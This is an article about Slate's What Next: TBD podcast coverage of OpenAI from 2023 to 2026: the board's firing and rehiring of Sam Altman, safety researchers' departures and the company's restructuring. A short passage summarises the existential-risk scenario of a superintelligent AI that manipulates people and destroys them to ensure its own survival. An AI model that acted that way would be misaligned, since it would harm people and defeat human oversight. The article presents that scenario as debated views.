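# Lizzie O'Leary's What Next: TBD on the OpenAI board crisis and Sam Altman, 2023 to 2026

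## The podcast, OpenAI's structure and the firing of Sam Altman

What Next: TBD is a podcast about technology, power and the future from the online magazine Slate, hosted by the journalist Lizzie O'Leary. Between November 2023 and 2026, the show returned several times to OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back within days. The crisis made the public notice OpenAI's unusual structure, which ChatGPT's success had drawn attention away from. A charity governed the company, and the charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected.

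TBD runs on Fridays and Sundays in the feed of What Next, Slate's daily news podcast. On its *What Next* page, Slate calls O'Leary a "guide to the tech industry and the world it's creating". She came to the show from business reporting. Crosscut's *Lizzie O'Leary*, a speaker profile for a 2023 festival, lists work for CNN, Bloomberg News and the New York Times Magazine, and a radio programme, Marketplace Weekend, that she created and hosted. An episode usually has one guest, often a reporter. The episode of 1 December 2023, available on Podchaser as a machine transcript, illustrates the format. It opens with a montage of year-old news clips about ChatGPT. O'Leary then narrates from a script, cutting in short pieces of her interview with Karen Hao, a journalist who had covered AI for years. She gives her name and the show's subject ("technology, power, and how the future will be determined"),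 and after a break the two talk at length, for about half an hour in all. The episodes depend heavily on the choice of guest, because the guest does much of the explaining.

### OpenAI's structure, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The founders had considered other models, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article written during the board crisis. They saw no realistic way to set up a government project. They could have founded a start-up with venture capital, but they did not want a single profit-seeking company to control an AI more capable than any human, so they chose a charity. They set out to raise $1 billion. Elon Musk said he gave $100 million of it, but it is unclear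 whether they ever raised the full amount.

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. It therefore created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, which is a form of business in which a general partner is in charge and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the returns. The nonprofit became the general partner, and investors and employees became limited partners. OpenAI called the hybrid a "capped-profit" company because the limited partners' returns had a ceiling.

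First-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, could earn up to 100 times the money they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch's report on the announcement used the example of a $10 million investment, for which the cap is $1 billion. If that stake earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. TechCrunch noted a worry that OpenAI would end up no different from other AI start-ups. That worry has some support, because hardly any investment returns a hundredfold, and the cap takes nothing below that point. OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff, so the cap was meant for the case in which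 the company built AGI.

Later investors got different terms. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected the multiple to fall over time. Altman put it in "single digits" by 2021, according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Under a fivefold cap, for example, the same $10 million could return at most $50 million.

Besides the cap, the 2019 terms set strict rules about who made decisions. OpenAI LP owed its first legal duty to the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's statement of principles, and the nonprofit's board controlled the company. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. The paperwork opened with this statement in a large purple box. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time. When the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, as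 in a decision about payouts, only directors without a stake could vote.

Microsoft invested under these terms in July 2019, but it was not part of the first round, so the hundredfold figure does not apply to its deal. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who then chaired the board, saw no contradiction with the founding ideals because OpenAI could choose whether to license its technology and would refuse any licence that went against the mission. By the end of 2023 Microsoft's investment had reached $13 billion, the figure O'Leary gave her listeners. None of OpenAI's directors came from Microsoft.

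The board had changed by then. In March 2019 it had eight members: Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever from the staff, and Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley from outside. By November 2023 it had six. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever remained, along with D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The sixth was Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who had been a director since 2021. Hoffman had left in March 2023, and Platformer judged that the balance had arguably tipped away from business interests. The smaller board needed only four votes for a majority, and there were exactly four directors besides Altman and Brockman.

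Altman knew that the board had this power. In the spring of 2023 he had told an interviewer that it could fire him. Fortune (2024) reported that when he commented on that remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos, two months after the crisis, he said, "The board did that." He added that he had been confused and caught off guard, "but this is the structure". That structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, The Information's *TITV Special Edition* (2025) reported. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests.

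### From the firing to the return, 17 to 21 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) published a notice titled *OpenAI announces leadership transition*. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, and it no longer had confidence in him. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would serve as interim chief executive. Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job. By Brockman's account, which Fortune (2023) carried, Sutskever told Altman the news first, then told Brockman on a separate call. Brockman resigned in solidarity. OpenAI declined to explain what Altman had not been candid about.

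In the notice, OpenAI described the majority of its board as independent. This was true of the four directors who remained, three of whom did not work for the company. But that morning the independent directors had held only three of the six seats, so they could not have removed Altman without Sutskever.

Over the next two days, people at OpenAI gave conflicting explanations. Sutskever told a staff meeting that removing Altman was necessary for OpenAI to build AGI that benefits everyone, and some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. On Saturday 18 November, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the decision was due to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board, and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Platformer wrote that such statements all but exonerated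 Altman, and that the board's silence let him become the hero of the story.

Altman and his allies spent the weekend campaigning for his return. Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace Altman, supported rehiring him, although she had reportedly raised concerns with the board about "a race to the bottom on safety" (Fortune, 2024). On Sunday 19 November, according to GZERO Media's *A chaotic shakeup at OpenAI*, the board affirmed its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. That night Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit.

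Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's staff more leverage. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of the 700-odd employees had signed a letter saying that they would quit unless Altman and Brockman came back. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, apologised the same day for his part and said that he wanted both men reinstated. Shear, the board's second interim chief, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

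Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman; Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board. In a post that Robison (2023) quoted, Taylor described the task ahead as building "a qualified and diverse board" and improving governance. Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

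Nobody in those five days had seriously disputed the board's legal right to do what it did. The 2019 documents put the mission ahead of money, but they gave the directors no power to stop employees from walking out together or an investor from hiring the chief executive they had fired. The board had a duty to disregard investors, but the company could not run without them and needed fresh capital. ChatGPT was not close to making a profit, and a former employee described the company to Platformer as "a money incinerator".

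### What the public knew about the directors' views on safety

What people already knew about three of the directors gave some support to the view that the crisis was a clash over AI safety. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of giving that do the most good for the money. Its members were early funders of research into the long-term consequences of AI, and they feared that progress would speed up, compound, and produce a superintelligence before anybody had prepared for it. These ties are only weak evidence of why the two women voted as they did. Less than two months before the firing, Platformer's writer had asked Toner on stage whether she would really use the board's power to halt OpenAI's work on AGI, and she had avoided the question.

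OpenAI's launch of GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT, at a developer conference that November reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Platformer called GPTs a first step toward agents, programs that carry out more complicated tasks on a user's behalf. Safety researchers worry a good deal about agents. His reported anger and his remark to the staff made a safety motive easier to believe in his case than in any other director's at the time, but he was also the one who changed sides within three days.

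Shear and Toner both denied this, as Lightcap had in his message. Shear wrote after his appointment that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety and that its reasoning was "completely different". Toner, on leaving the board, wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Her denial carries the most weight because she had taken part in the decision. Lightcap had not, and he was trying to calm a workforce in uproar. Shear had only just arrived, and he can't have been shown much of the evidence if he had to threaten to resign to see it.

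Safety and candour were related issues. The board said Altman's lack of candour kept it from carrying out its responsibilities, the main one being to judge whether the company was keeping to its mission. Directors who doubt what the chief executive tells them cannot make that judgement, whether or not they disagree with him about particular products. Platformer pointed to one place where the two issues could have overlapped. Altman was reportedly seeking billions for a new company to make AI chips, which might speed up AI development considerably, while running an organisation with a duty of caution. In November 2023 nobody outside OpenAI could say what he had told the board about the chip company, or when. Fuller accounts came later. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports an interview with Toner, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* discusses seventy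 pages of Slack messages that Sutskever had compiled for the board.

### "Inside OpenAI's Implosion"

Slate released its first episode on the crisis, "Inside OpenAI's Implosion", on Tuesday 21 November, before the crisis was resolved. The guest was Mike Isaac, a technology reporter at the New York Times. No transcript has been found, and little can be inferred from the title, guest and date alone.

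Isaac was an obvious person to ask. He had been reporting on the affair since it began, according to the notes for *The Fight Over the Future of OpenAI*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us on which he also discussed it. He had earlier written *Super Pumped*, a book about Uber, another company that had forced out a famous chief executive. The choice also fits the show's habit of having reporters explain stories they are still covering, though the drawback in a week like this one is that they don't yet know how the story will end.

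The word "implosion" in Slate's title was a fair description of OpenAI when the episode came out. Nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave, and Altman apparently had a new job at Microsoft. Other journalists saw the situation similarly. *Mayhem at OpenAI + Our Interview With Sam Altman*, an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork from the same week, listed Altman as the "former chief executive of OpenAI", and Platformer wrote that the board stood "to lose everything". By Wednesday morning "implosion" no longer fit, because Altman was on his way back and the employees had no more reason to quit.

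## December 2023: the crisis as a failure of self-regulation

When TBD returned to OpenAI on Friday 1 December 2023, Altman had officially been chief executive again for two days. O'Leary's guest was Karen Hao, a contributing writer for the Atlantic who was working on a book about the AI industry. In its description of the episode, *A Moral War for A.I.*, Slate asks how worried people should be that Altman and his team were leading the push for AI. O'Leary presented the crisis as over and asked what it meant for the rest of the industry.

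### Hao's defence of the board

Hao started with the release of ChatGPT, which she said was the first time the public and policymakers had seen for themselves how powerful AI could be. Every company with the resources to build something similar took it as a signal to hurry, and she said she had never seen the whole field turn to one idea so fast. In an interview published a few days earlier in *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), Hao had described the effect inside OpenAI. Some employees had joined to build products, and ChatGPT convinced them that they should launch more. Others had joined because they believed the nonprofit could "slam the brakes on the commercialization". They saw 100 million people using the tool, some of them abusively, and concluded that they had been right to be afraid.

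O'Leary told listeners that a contradiction was "baked into the founding of OpenAI", a nonprofit in which only a small part was supposed to make a profit. This compresses the history, because OpenAI created its capped-profit company four years after the founding, and by 2023 that company made the products and held Microsoft's money. Hao gave a fuller explanation in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview from the same period. Musk in particular was worried about Google, which was hiring much of the field's talent. The founders then recruited Sutskever, who believed that existing techniques would produce intelligent behaviour if researchers fed them far more data and computing power. That approach was far too expensive for donations to cover. So the contradiction lay between OpenAI's purpose and the kind of research it chose, and a charity with a cheaper research programme might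 have avoided it.

Hao's main claim in the episode was that "the board kind of did its job". She described OpenAI's structure as an elaborate attempt at self-regulation, in which a company sets limits on its own conduct without a law requiring them. She said everyone involved had accepted that the board could fire a chief executive who strayed from the mission, and that Altman had been a key author of the rules. She thought critics were right to object to how the board fired Altman, but wrong to object to the firing itself.

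A later review supports both parts of this judgement. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. The firm found that the old board had acted "within its broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. OpenAI released only this summary, and announced its full confidence in Altman at the same time. The company had no reason to flatter the old directors, so the findings in their favour are more credible than the rest.

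O'Leary called the affair "a morality play for the industry" and said that, with so much money at stake, the idea of self-regulation in AI "seems almost painfully naive". Hao agreed, saying that OpenAI had tried the best version of self-regulation anyone could devise "and it still fell apart".

Two of the ousted directors later made the same argument. Toner and McCauley (2024), in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, wrote that they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that its structure could be a model for others, but had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". In a passage that Hetzner quoted, they wrote that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, also cited the turmoil as evidence of the shortcomings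 of self-regulation. Altman had held up the board's power to fire him as an important safeguard. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's reply: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad".

An obvious objection is that this particular board blundered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely sided with the directors, wrote in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) that they had acted with "basically no explanation, no plan". Toner and McCauley also have a motive for blaming profit incentives, since doing so takes some of the blame off them. Hao told Big Think that employees grew angrier the longer the board kept silent, so a proper explanation might have kept some of them on the board's side.

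A better statement from the board probably would not have kept enough employees, because it would not have changed what they stood to lose. Hao cited reporting that put average pay at OpenAI at roughly $800,000 to $1 million a year, perhaps 60 percent of it in stock that would be worthless if the company collapsed. Some employees had bought houses counting on that stock, and others needed their jobs to stay in the United States.

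### Altman's power and the board of three

O'Leary asked whether Altman now had more power than before. "I would guess yes", Hao said. Altman had given up his board seat, which she considered a real concession, but she doubted he would have accepted the new directors unless he expected to make allies of them. She acknowledged that this was uncertain, since she had thought the previous board was on his side too until it fired him.

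O'Leary had said in her introduction that "the original board is gone", which was wrong. D'Angelo was still a director, and Altman had said he was excited to continue working with him in a message to staff that OpenAI published two days earlier. The mistake makes Altman's victory look more complete than it was. D'Angelo had already helped dismiss Altman once and was now one of the three people who could do so again. Hao's guess about allies fits Taylor and Summers much better than D'Angelo.

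Hao was right about the direction of events, though. Altman got his board seat back in March 2024. In *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, Mowshowitz judged that Altman was "firmly back in control", but added that the new directors had no known strong ties to him and might not side with him in another crisis.

The board of December 2023 had three members, all men, and O'Leary asked Hao whether it worried her that such a small group held so much power. Hao said it would worry her "whether or not they're all men". She said that including one woman or one non-white director would have given people a false sense that the board represented them, and she doubted that any three people could represent society. She had told Hendrix that nearly everyone in the world had watched with no say in the outcome.

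When Altman rejoined the board, OpenAI also elected three women: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board was no longer all male, but the appointments did little to address Hao's complaint. The board grew from three members to seven, and the newcomers came from the top of business and philanthropy. No company board, however large, could meet Hao's standard, so her argument makes more sense as a case for outside regulation.

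O'Leary had recently been in San Francisco, where every other billboard seemed to advertise an AI company, and she asked how anyone could know how much AI already affected their lives. "We don't", Hao said. AI was plainly having a large effect, but nobody outside the companies knew whose systems were in use where. A patient who doesn't know which system a doctor relies on can't judge how far to trust it, or whom to challenge if it is wrong. Regulators can't write sensible rules for uses they don't know about. Hao said the companies kept quiet to protect their competitive position, and OpenAI also argued that disclosure would be dangerous.

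O'Leary asked what people outside the technology industry should do. Hao suggested that parents ask schools which AI tools they use, that residents ask city officials how they will ensure accountability for such tools, and that customers withdraw their money from companies that behave badly. These are modest remedies for the problem she had described, because a parent who learns a product's name still has no influence over the company that makes it. Hao had been more pointed with Hendrix about what governments should change, saying that officials always consulted the AI companies but consulted workers, small businesses and civil society groups only if there was time.

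### Techno-optimists, "doomers" and present-day harms

O'Leary said that OpenAI was split in ideology as well as structure, and she called the ideological camps "the techno-optimists" and "the AI doomers". According to Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, doomers fear that advanced AI could decide to eliminate humanity, for instance to gain more power. Their opponents believe that AI will speed up science and save lives, so delaying it does harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had recently set out this view in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode, traces the doomer movement itself to the Extropians, a group of extreme techno-optimists in the 1980s.

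When O'Leary asked her to explain the fears to someone outside Silicon Valley, Hao described a second dispute, between people worried about present-day harms and people worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The argument for existential risk, as Hao told it, starts from the premise that AI systems are intelligent. They could learn from their data in months, while people need years to get an education. They could also pass everything they learned to other systems at once, without the disagreements and misunderstandings that arise when people pool what they know. Developers might therefore soon produce a superintelligence that could outwit and manipulate people. If its goal was to survive and humans got in the way, it might destroy them.

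Hao called this "an extremely hypothetical scenario" for three reasons. Scientists don't agree on what intelligence is, and it is unclear whether anyone is succeeding in creating it in a machine. Digital systems also lack bodies, which are part of what allows people to do dangerous things in the world.

Hao cited harms that had already happened. Self-driving cars had killed pedestrians, face recognition systems had contributed to the wrongful arrests of Black men in the United States, and hiring algorithms had learned not to hire women. She said people who work on such cases believe that fixing today's problems is also the way to get better AI later. The other side, she said, responds that anyone who looks further ahead has to deal in hypotheticals.

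Two of Hao's three reasons are weaker than they look. A system that could outplan its makers would be dangerous whether or not scientists agreed to call it intelligent. Its lack of a body matters less if it can manipulate people, as it does in the scenario Hao described. Her most important reason is her doubt that companies can build such a system at all.

People who take existential risk seriously have answered it directly. Nate Soares, co-author of a book on the danger, spoke on a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. A major point of the podcast is that AI companies are explicitly trying to build superintelligence and that their own chief executives acknowledge the threat. In *The AI Doomers*, Soares and Connor Leahy, who also advocates a worldwide halt, argue that developers of current systems cannot see why a model behaves as it does, that models behave in ways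 nobody intended, and that making a system pursue its makers' goals remains an unsolved problem. If they are right, the danger is still a forecast, but it is based partly on observations of existing AI and not only on assumptions about future AI.

Hao had not changed her mind by July 2026, when she said in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman* that the concept of artificial general intelligence was not "scientifically grounded". Yet she shares one of the doomers' worries. In *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale w/ Karen Hao*, she argued for AI systems with a narrow, well-defined task, because their developers can work out in advance how they might fail. Soares and Leahy similarly complain about systems that nobody understands.

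The two disputes are separate, because people whose main concern was wrongful arrests or biased hiring belonged to neither of the camps O'Leary had named. This helps explain why Hao was unhappy with the whole affair, whoever won. She told Hendrix that the US government's recent executive order on AI contained sound ideas about testing and discrimination, with existential-risk concerns "stapled on". She attributed this to officials' reliance on companies such as OpenAI.

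Toner does not clearly belong to either camp. When asked in May 2024 what worried her about AI, she began with credit approvals, housing and criminal justice, according to Mowshowitz's notes on the interview. Her answer exasperated Mowshowitz, who thinks existential risk is far more important.

### Safety or honesty

In the episode, O'Leary reported Hao's view that a fight between OpenAI's charitable and commercial sides had been "almost inevitable". That explains the tension, but it doesn't show that the tension made four directors vote to fire Altman on 17 November. Hao had told Hendrix that outsiders had "absolutely no idea" why the board acted, yet in the same interview she described the firing as the result of a clash between the factions' leaders. O'Leary was more careful, reminding Hao that nobody knew the detailed reasons and asking whether they would ever come out. Hao answered that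 only a tiny handful of people knew them, and that the directors would have to provide the details.

They began to come out six days later. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members*, reported on Toner's interview with the Wall Street Journal. Toner said the firing was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, but would not describe specific incidents.

In May 2024 Helen Toner gave her account of the firing on a podcast, the TED AI Show. *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member* reproduces her remarks, in which she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said he could always explain away each incident, but all four directors who fired him eventually "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". By her account, two executives had also told the board in October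 2023 that they did not trust him, and had spoken of "psychological abuse", though they later tried to take this back. The directors told almost nobody about their plan because they expected Altman to fight them if he found out, which explains much of the secrecy that Hao and others had criticised.

Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical essay, went through her examples one by one, and they vary a good deal in strength:

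- **The launch of ChatGPT.** The board learned of it on Twitter. Altman replied that it was a low-key research release of a model that had been available for months. Staff had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.
- **The OpenAI Startup Fund.** Altman did not tell the board that he owned this investment fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI said that the fund was in his name only for convenience and that he had no financial interest in it.
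- **Safety processes.** Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety procedures. She gave no details.
- **The attempt to remove Toner.** She had co-written a paper that rated the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, above OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. The New York Times reported that he had told them McCauley wanted her gone, which McCauley called "absolutely false".

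The ChatGPT example got the most attention, but it is the weakest of the four. Mowshowitz checked with Toner's side and reported that Altman had withheld information about the launch and the fund but had not lied about them. The attempt to remove her would be the most serious if true, because a chief executive who deceives directors to change the board's membership interferes with his own oversight. The sceptical essay called the public evidence for this attempt equivocal because it came from Toner and anonymous sources. By 2026 the allegation of dishonesty was familiar enough that *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, an interview with the investigative journalist, treats it as the known reason for the firing.

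Doubts about Altman's honesty explain the vote better than a clash over safety does. The board gave lack of candour as the reason in its original notice, and Toner and WilmerHale both described a loss of trust. WilmerHale also ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as the cause. Toner and OpenAI's new leaders agreed on little else, so their agreement here is more persuasive. But each side had a reason to play down safety. OpenAI had customers to reassure, and Toner had spent months answering the charge that she wanted to stop the company's work.

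Still, the two explanations are connected, most clearly through the safety procedures. If Toner is right, some of what Altman misreported to the board was about safety. Hao's later reporting suggests another link. OpenAI's optimists and its doomers each told her that Altman was one of them. In 2023 she had told Big Think that some employees found him hard to read and even "a little bit duplicitous". If a leader lets both camps believe he agrees with them, a disagreement about safety can stay hidden for a long time, and people will probably see it as a matter of trust when it surfaces.

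The conflict between money and mission explains Altman's return much better than it explains his firing. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that during the crisis an OpenAI lawyer warned her that the firing could bring the company down, and that she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. She replied that even the destruction of OpenAI might be consistent with its mission.

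## 2024 and 2025: safety departures and the change of corporate structure

TBD covered OpenAI at least twice in the first half of 2024, both times because someone had accused the company of taking what belonged to them. The guest on 5 January was Megan Morrone of Axios, and the subject was the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Slate's episode list. The 24 May episode was about an actress's accusation that the company had taken her voice.

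### "Scarlett Johansson vs OpenAI"

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Many people thought that one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with a virtual assistant. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman had named *Her* as his favourite science fiction film, and he posted the word "her" in the week of the demonstration. A week after the demonstration, Johansson said that Altman had spent months trying to hire her as a voice for ChatGPT. According to Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice*, he had told her that her voice "would be comforting to people", and she had declined. NPR (2024) reported that her lawyers sent OpenAI two letters asking how it had made Sky. OpenAI withdrew the voice but said that it belonged to another actress and was not an imitation.

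On 22 May the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had hired the other actress months before Altman first approached Johansson. This is good evidence against the most damaging version of the story, in which OpenAI copied Johansson because she had refused. It doesn't explain why Altman, by her account, asked her to reconsider two days before the demonstration, or why he then invited the comparison.

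Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at the news site Vox, was the guest on TBD's *Scarlett Johansson vs OpenAI*. Slate's description of the episode presents the dispute as a reminder of what AI means for intellectual property and "one's own basic human likeness". It does not mention that OpenAI's leading safety researchers were leaving that month, which Samuel had reported on in detail a week earlier. No transcript of the episode has surfaced, so it is unclear whether she discussed the departures.

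### The departures of May 2024

On 14 May, the day after the demonstration, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike resigned within hours. The two had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years.

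Sutskever said when he left that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike was more critical, writing on 17 May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI broke up the team the same week and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to its promised share of computing power.

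Leike's complaint is some of the best evidence that commercial and safety aims conflicted at OpenAI. He was a senior manager speaking under his own name, and he described a scarce resource that products and safety research both needed. However, he was describing the company's priorities, and he hadn't been on the board that fired Altman. His account makes the commercial pressure more credible, but the most likely reason for the firing is still that the directors did not trust Altman.

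Samuel also reported on the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign, and her Vox colleague Kelsey Piper obtained the documents. The agreements forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned as part of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on AI governance, refused. He said the equity he was risking made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth, and he told Samuel he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle AGI responsibly.

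Altman wrote on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity, that the clause allowing it to do so should not have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Four days later, Piper published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. He may have signed them without reading them closely. That week, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements.

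Until then, former staff could lose a fortune by complaining publicly, so their silence was almost worthless as evidence that all was well inside OpenAI. The agreements also weakened the kind of oversight that Hao had defended on TBD in December 2023. A charity's board that meets a few times a year relies on other people to tell it about problems, and former employees are among the few who know enough to do so.

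More people left over the following months. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken over the alignment work, went to Anthropic in August. Murati resigned in September, and Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, resigned in October. Of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo still had a role at OpenAI.

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee that at first included Altman. He left the committee in September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. OpenAI said at the time that the committee could delay the release of a model.

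### "Inside OpenAI's Empire"

Karen Hao returned to TBD on 23 May 2025, three days after her book *Empire of AI* came out. The description of Slate's *Inside OpenAI's Empire* (2025) is much harsher than the one for her first episode. It calls OpenAI "obsessed" with building AGI by any means necessary, "even if they don't quite know what that is".

Hao first had doubts about this in 2019, when she visited OpenAI's office as a reporter for MIT Technology Review. She found that Brockman and Sutskever could not say clearly what AGI was or why it deserved billions of dollars. Her profile of the company, published the next year, described it as secretive and drifting from its ideals. OpenAI then refused to speak to her for three years.

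OpenAI does define AGI, as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Hao cited this definition herself in *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale*, an episode of another podcast, and took it as an open statement that the company was "out for people's jobs". But the definition does not specify which jobs count or who decides when a system meets it. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different measure for their contract, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.

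This vagueness is central to the book's main claim. Hao allows that OpenAI's mission may have begun as sincere idealism, but argues that it became a way of gathering talent, money and power. A promise to benefit all of humanity attracts researchers who might not join an ordinary software company. It also helps justify raising enormous sums and resisting regulation, since any delay might let a less scrupulous developer build AGI first. And because nobody has defined AGI, or what would count as benefiting humanity, the company's leaders can reinterpret the mission whenever their plans change.

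Hao's defence of the board in December 2023 assumed that directors can tell when a chief executive strays from the mission. If the mission can be stretched to fit almost any plan, directors have very little to enforce, and a better board would not have solved the problem. Her later argument covers people who fear AI as well as those who want to sell it. In her interview with Democracy Now!, she spoke of "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley.

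OpenAI's mission attracted people like Leike and Kokotajlo, as Hao's theory predicts, but they left in 2024 because they judged that the company was failing it. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of what his family owned. A purely cynical slogan would not have had that effect, so it seems more accurate to say that the mission gave OpenAI's leaders power but also gave their critics grounds to object.

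Hao's explanation of the firing is less convincing. In the book's introduction, according to Big Think, she traces it to a rift between Altman's side, which believed that only a for-profit company could raise the money for AGI, and people who thought private capital would get in the way. OpenAI had been taking private capital for more than four years by November 2023, and distrust of Altman explains the vote better. The rift fits the argument of the following two years much better than it fits the firing.

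OpenAI did not cooperate with the book. Shortly before it came out, Altman wrote that he and the company had taken part in only two books about them, both by other authors. He suggested that some writers were intent on twisting things, but did not address any specific claim. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* put the book on its list of the best nonfiction of 2025 and noted that Hao was one of the few journalists to have had inside access to OpenAI.

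The most specific criticism came from the blogger Andy Masley, who showed in November 2025 that Hao had overstated a planned Google data centre's water use in Chile, relative to the local population's, by a factor of about a thousand. Hao acknowledged and corrected the error, which came from a confusion of units in her source material. The error is a reason to check the book's environmental figures before relying on them, but it doesn't affect her reporting from inside OpenAI.

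### The plan to end nonprofit control

When Hao's second episode came out, OpenAI was halfway through replacing the corporate structure she had discussed in her first. No TBD episode about the change has turned up, although one may exist, particularly from the autumn of 2025. On 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI published its restructuring plan, the show repeated an episode about people who buy stool for medical transplants, according to Slate's episode list. In the week of the company's reversal the following May, Slate released episodes on Elon Musk's political influence and on whether consumers wanted chatbots at all. The subject is dry. Introducing a discussion of it for Lawfare, Kevin Frazier conceded that many people would not rank corporate governance high among the problems of governing AI, but he argued that the legal incentives on companies like OpenAI would do a lot to shape the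 technology.

OpenAI's case for change was mainly financial. Investors disliked the caps on their returns and wanted ordinary shares. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a larger round in March 2025, could reduce its commitment by $10 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of that year. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029. Its reporter Sri Muppidi discussed the overhaul in TechFreedom's *OpenAI’s Tumultuous Corporate Reboot*. Altman and Taylor also argued that rivals, naming Anthropic and xAI, were already public benefit corporations. However, CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024.

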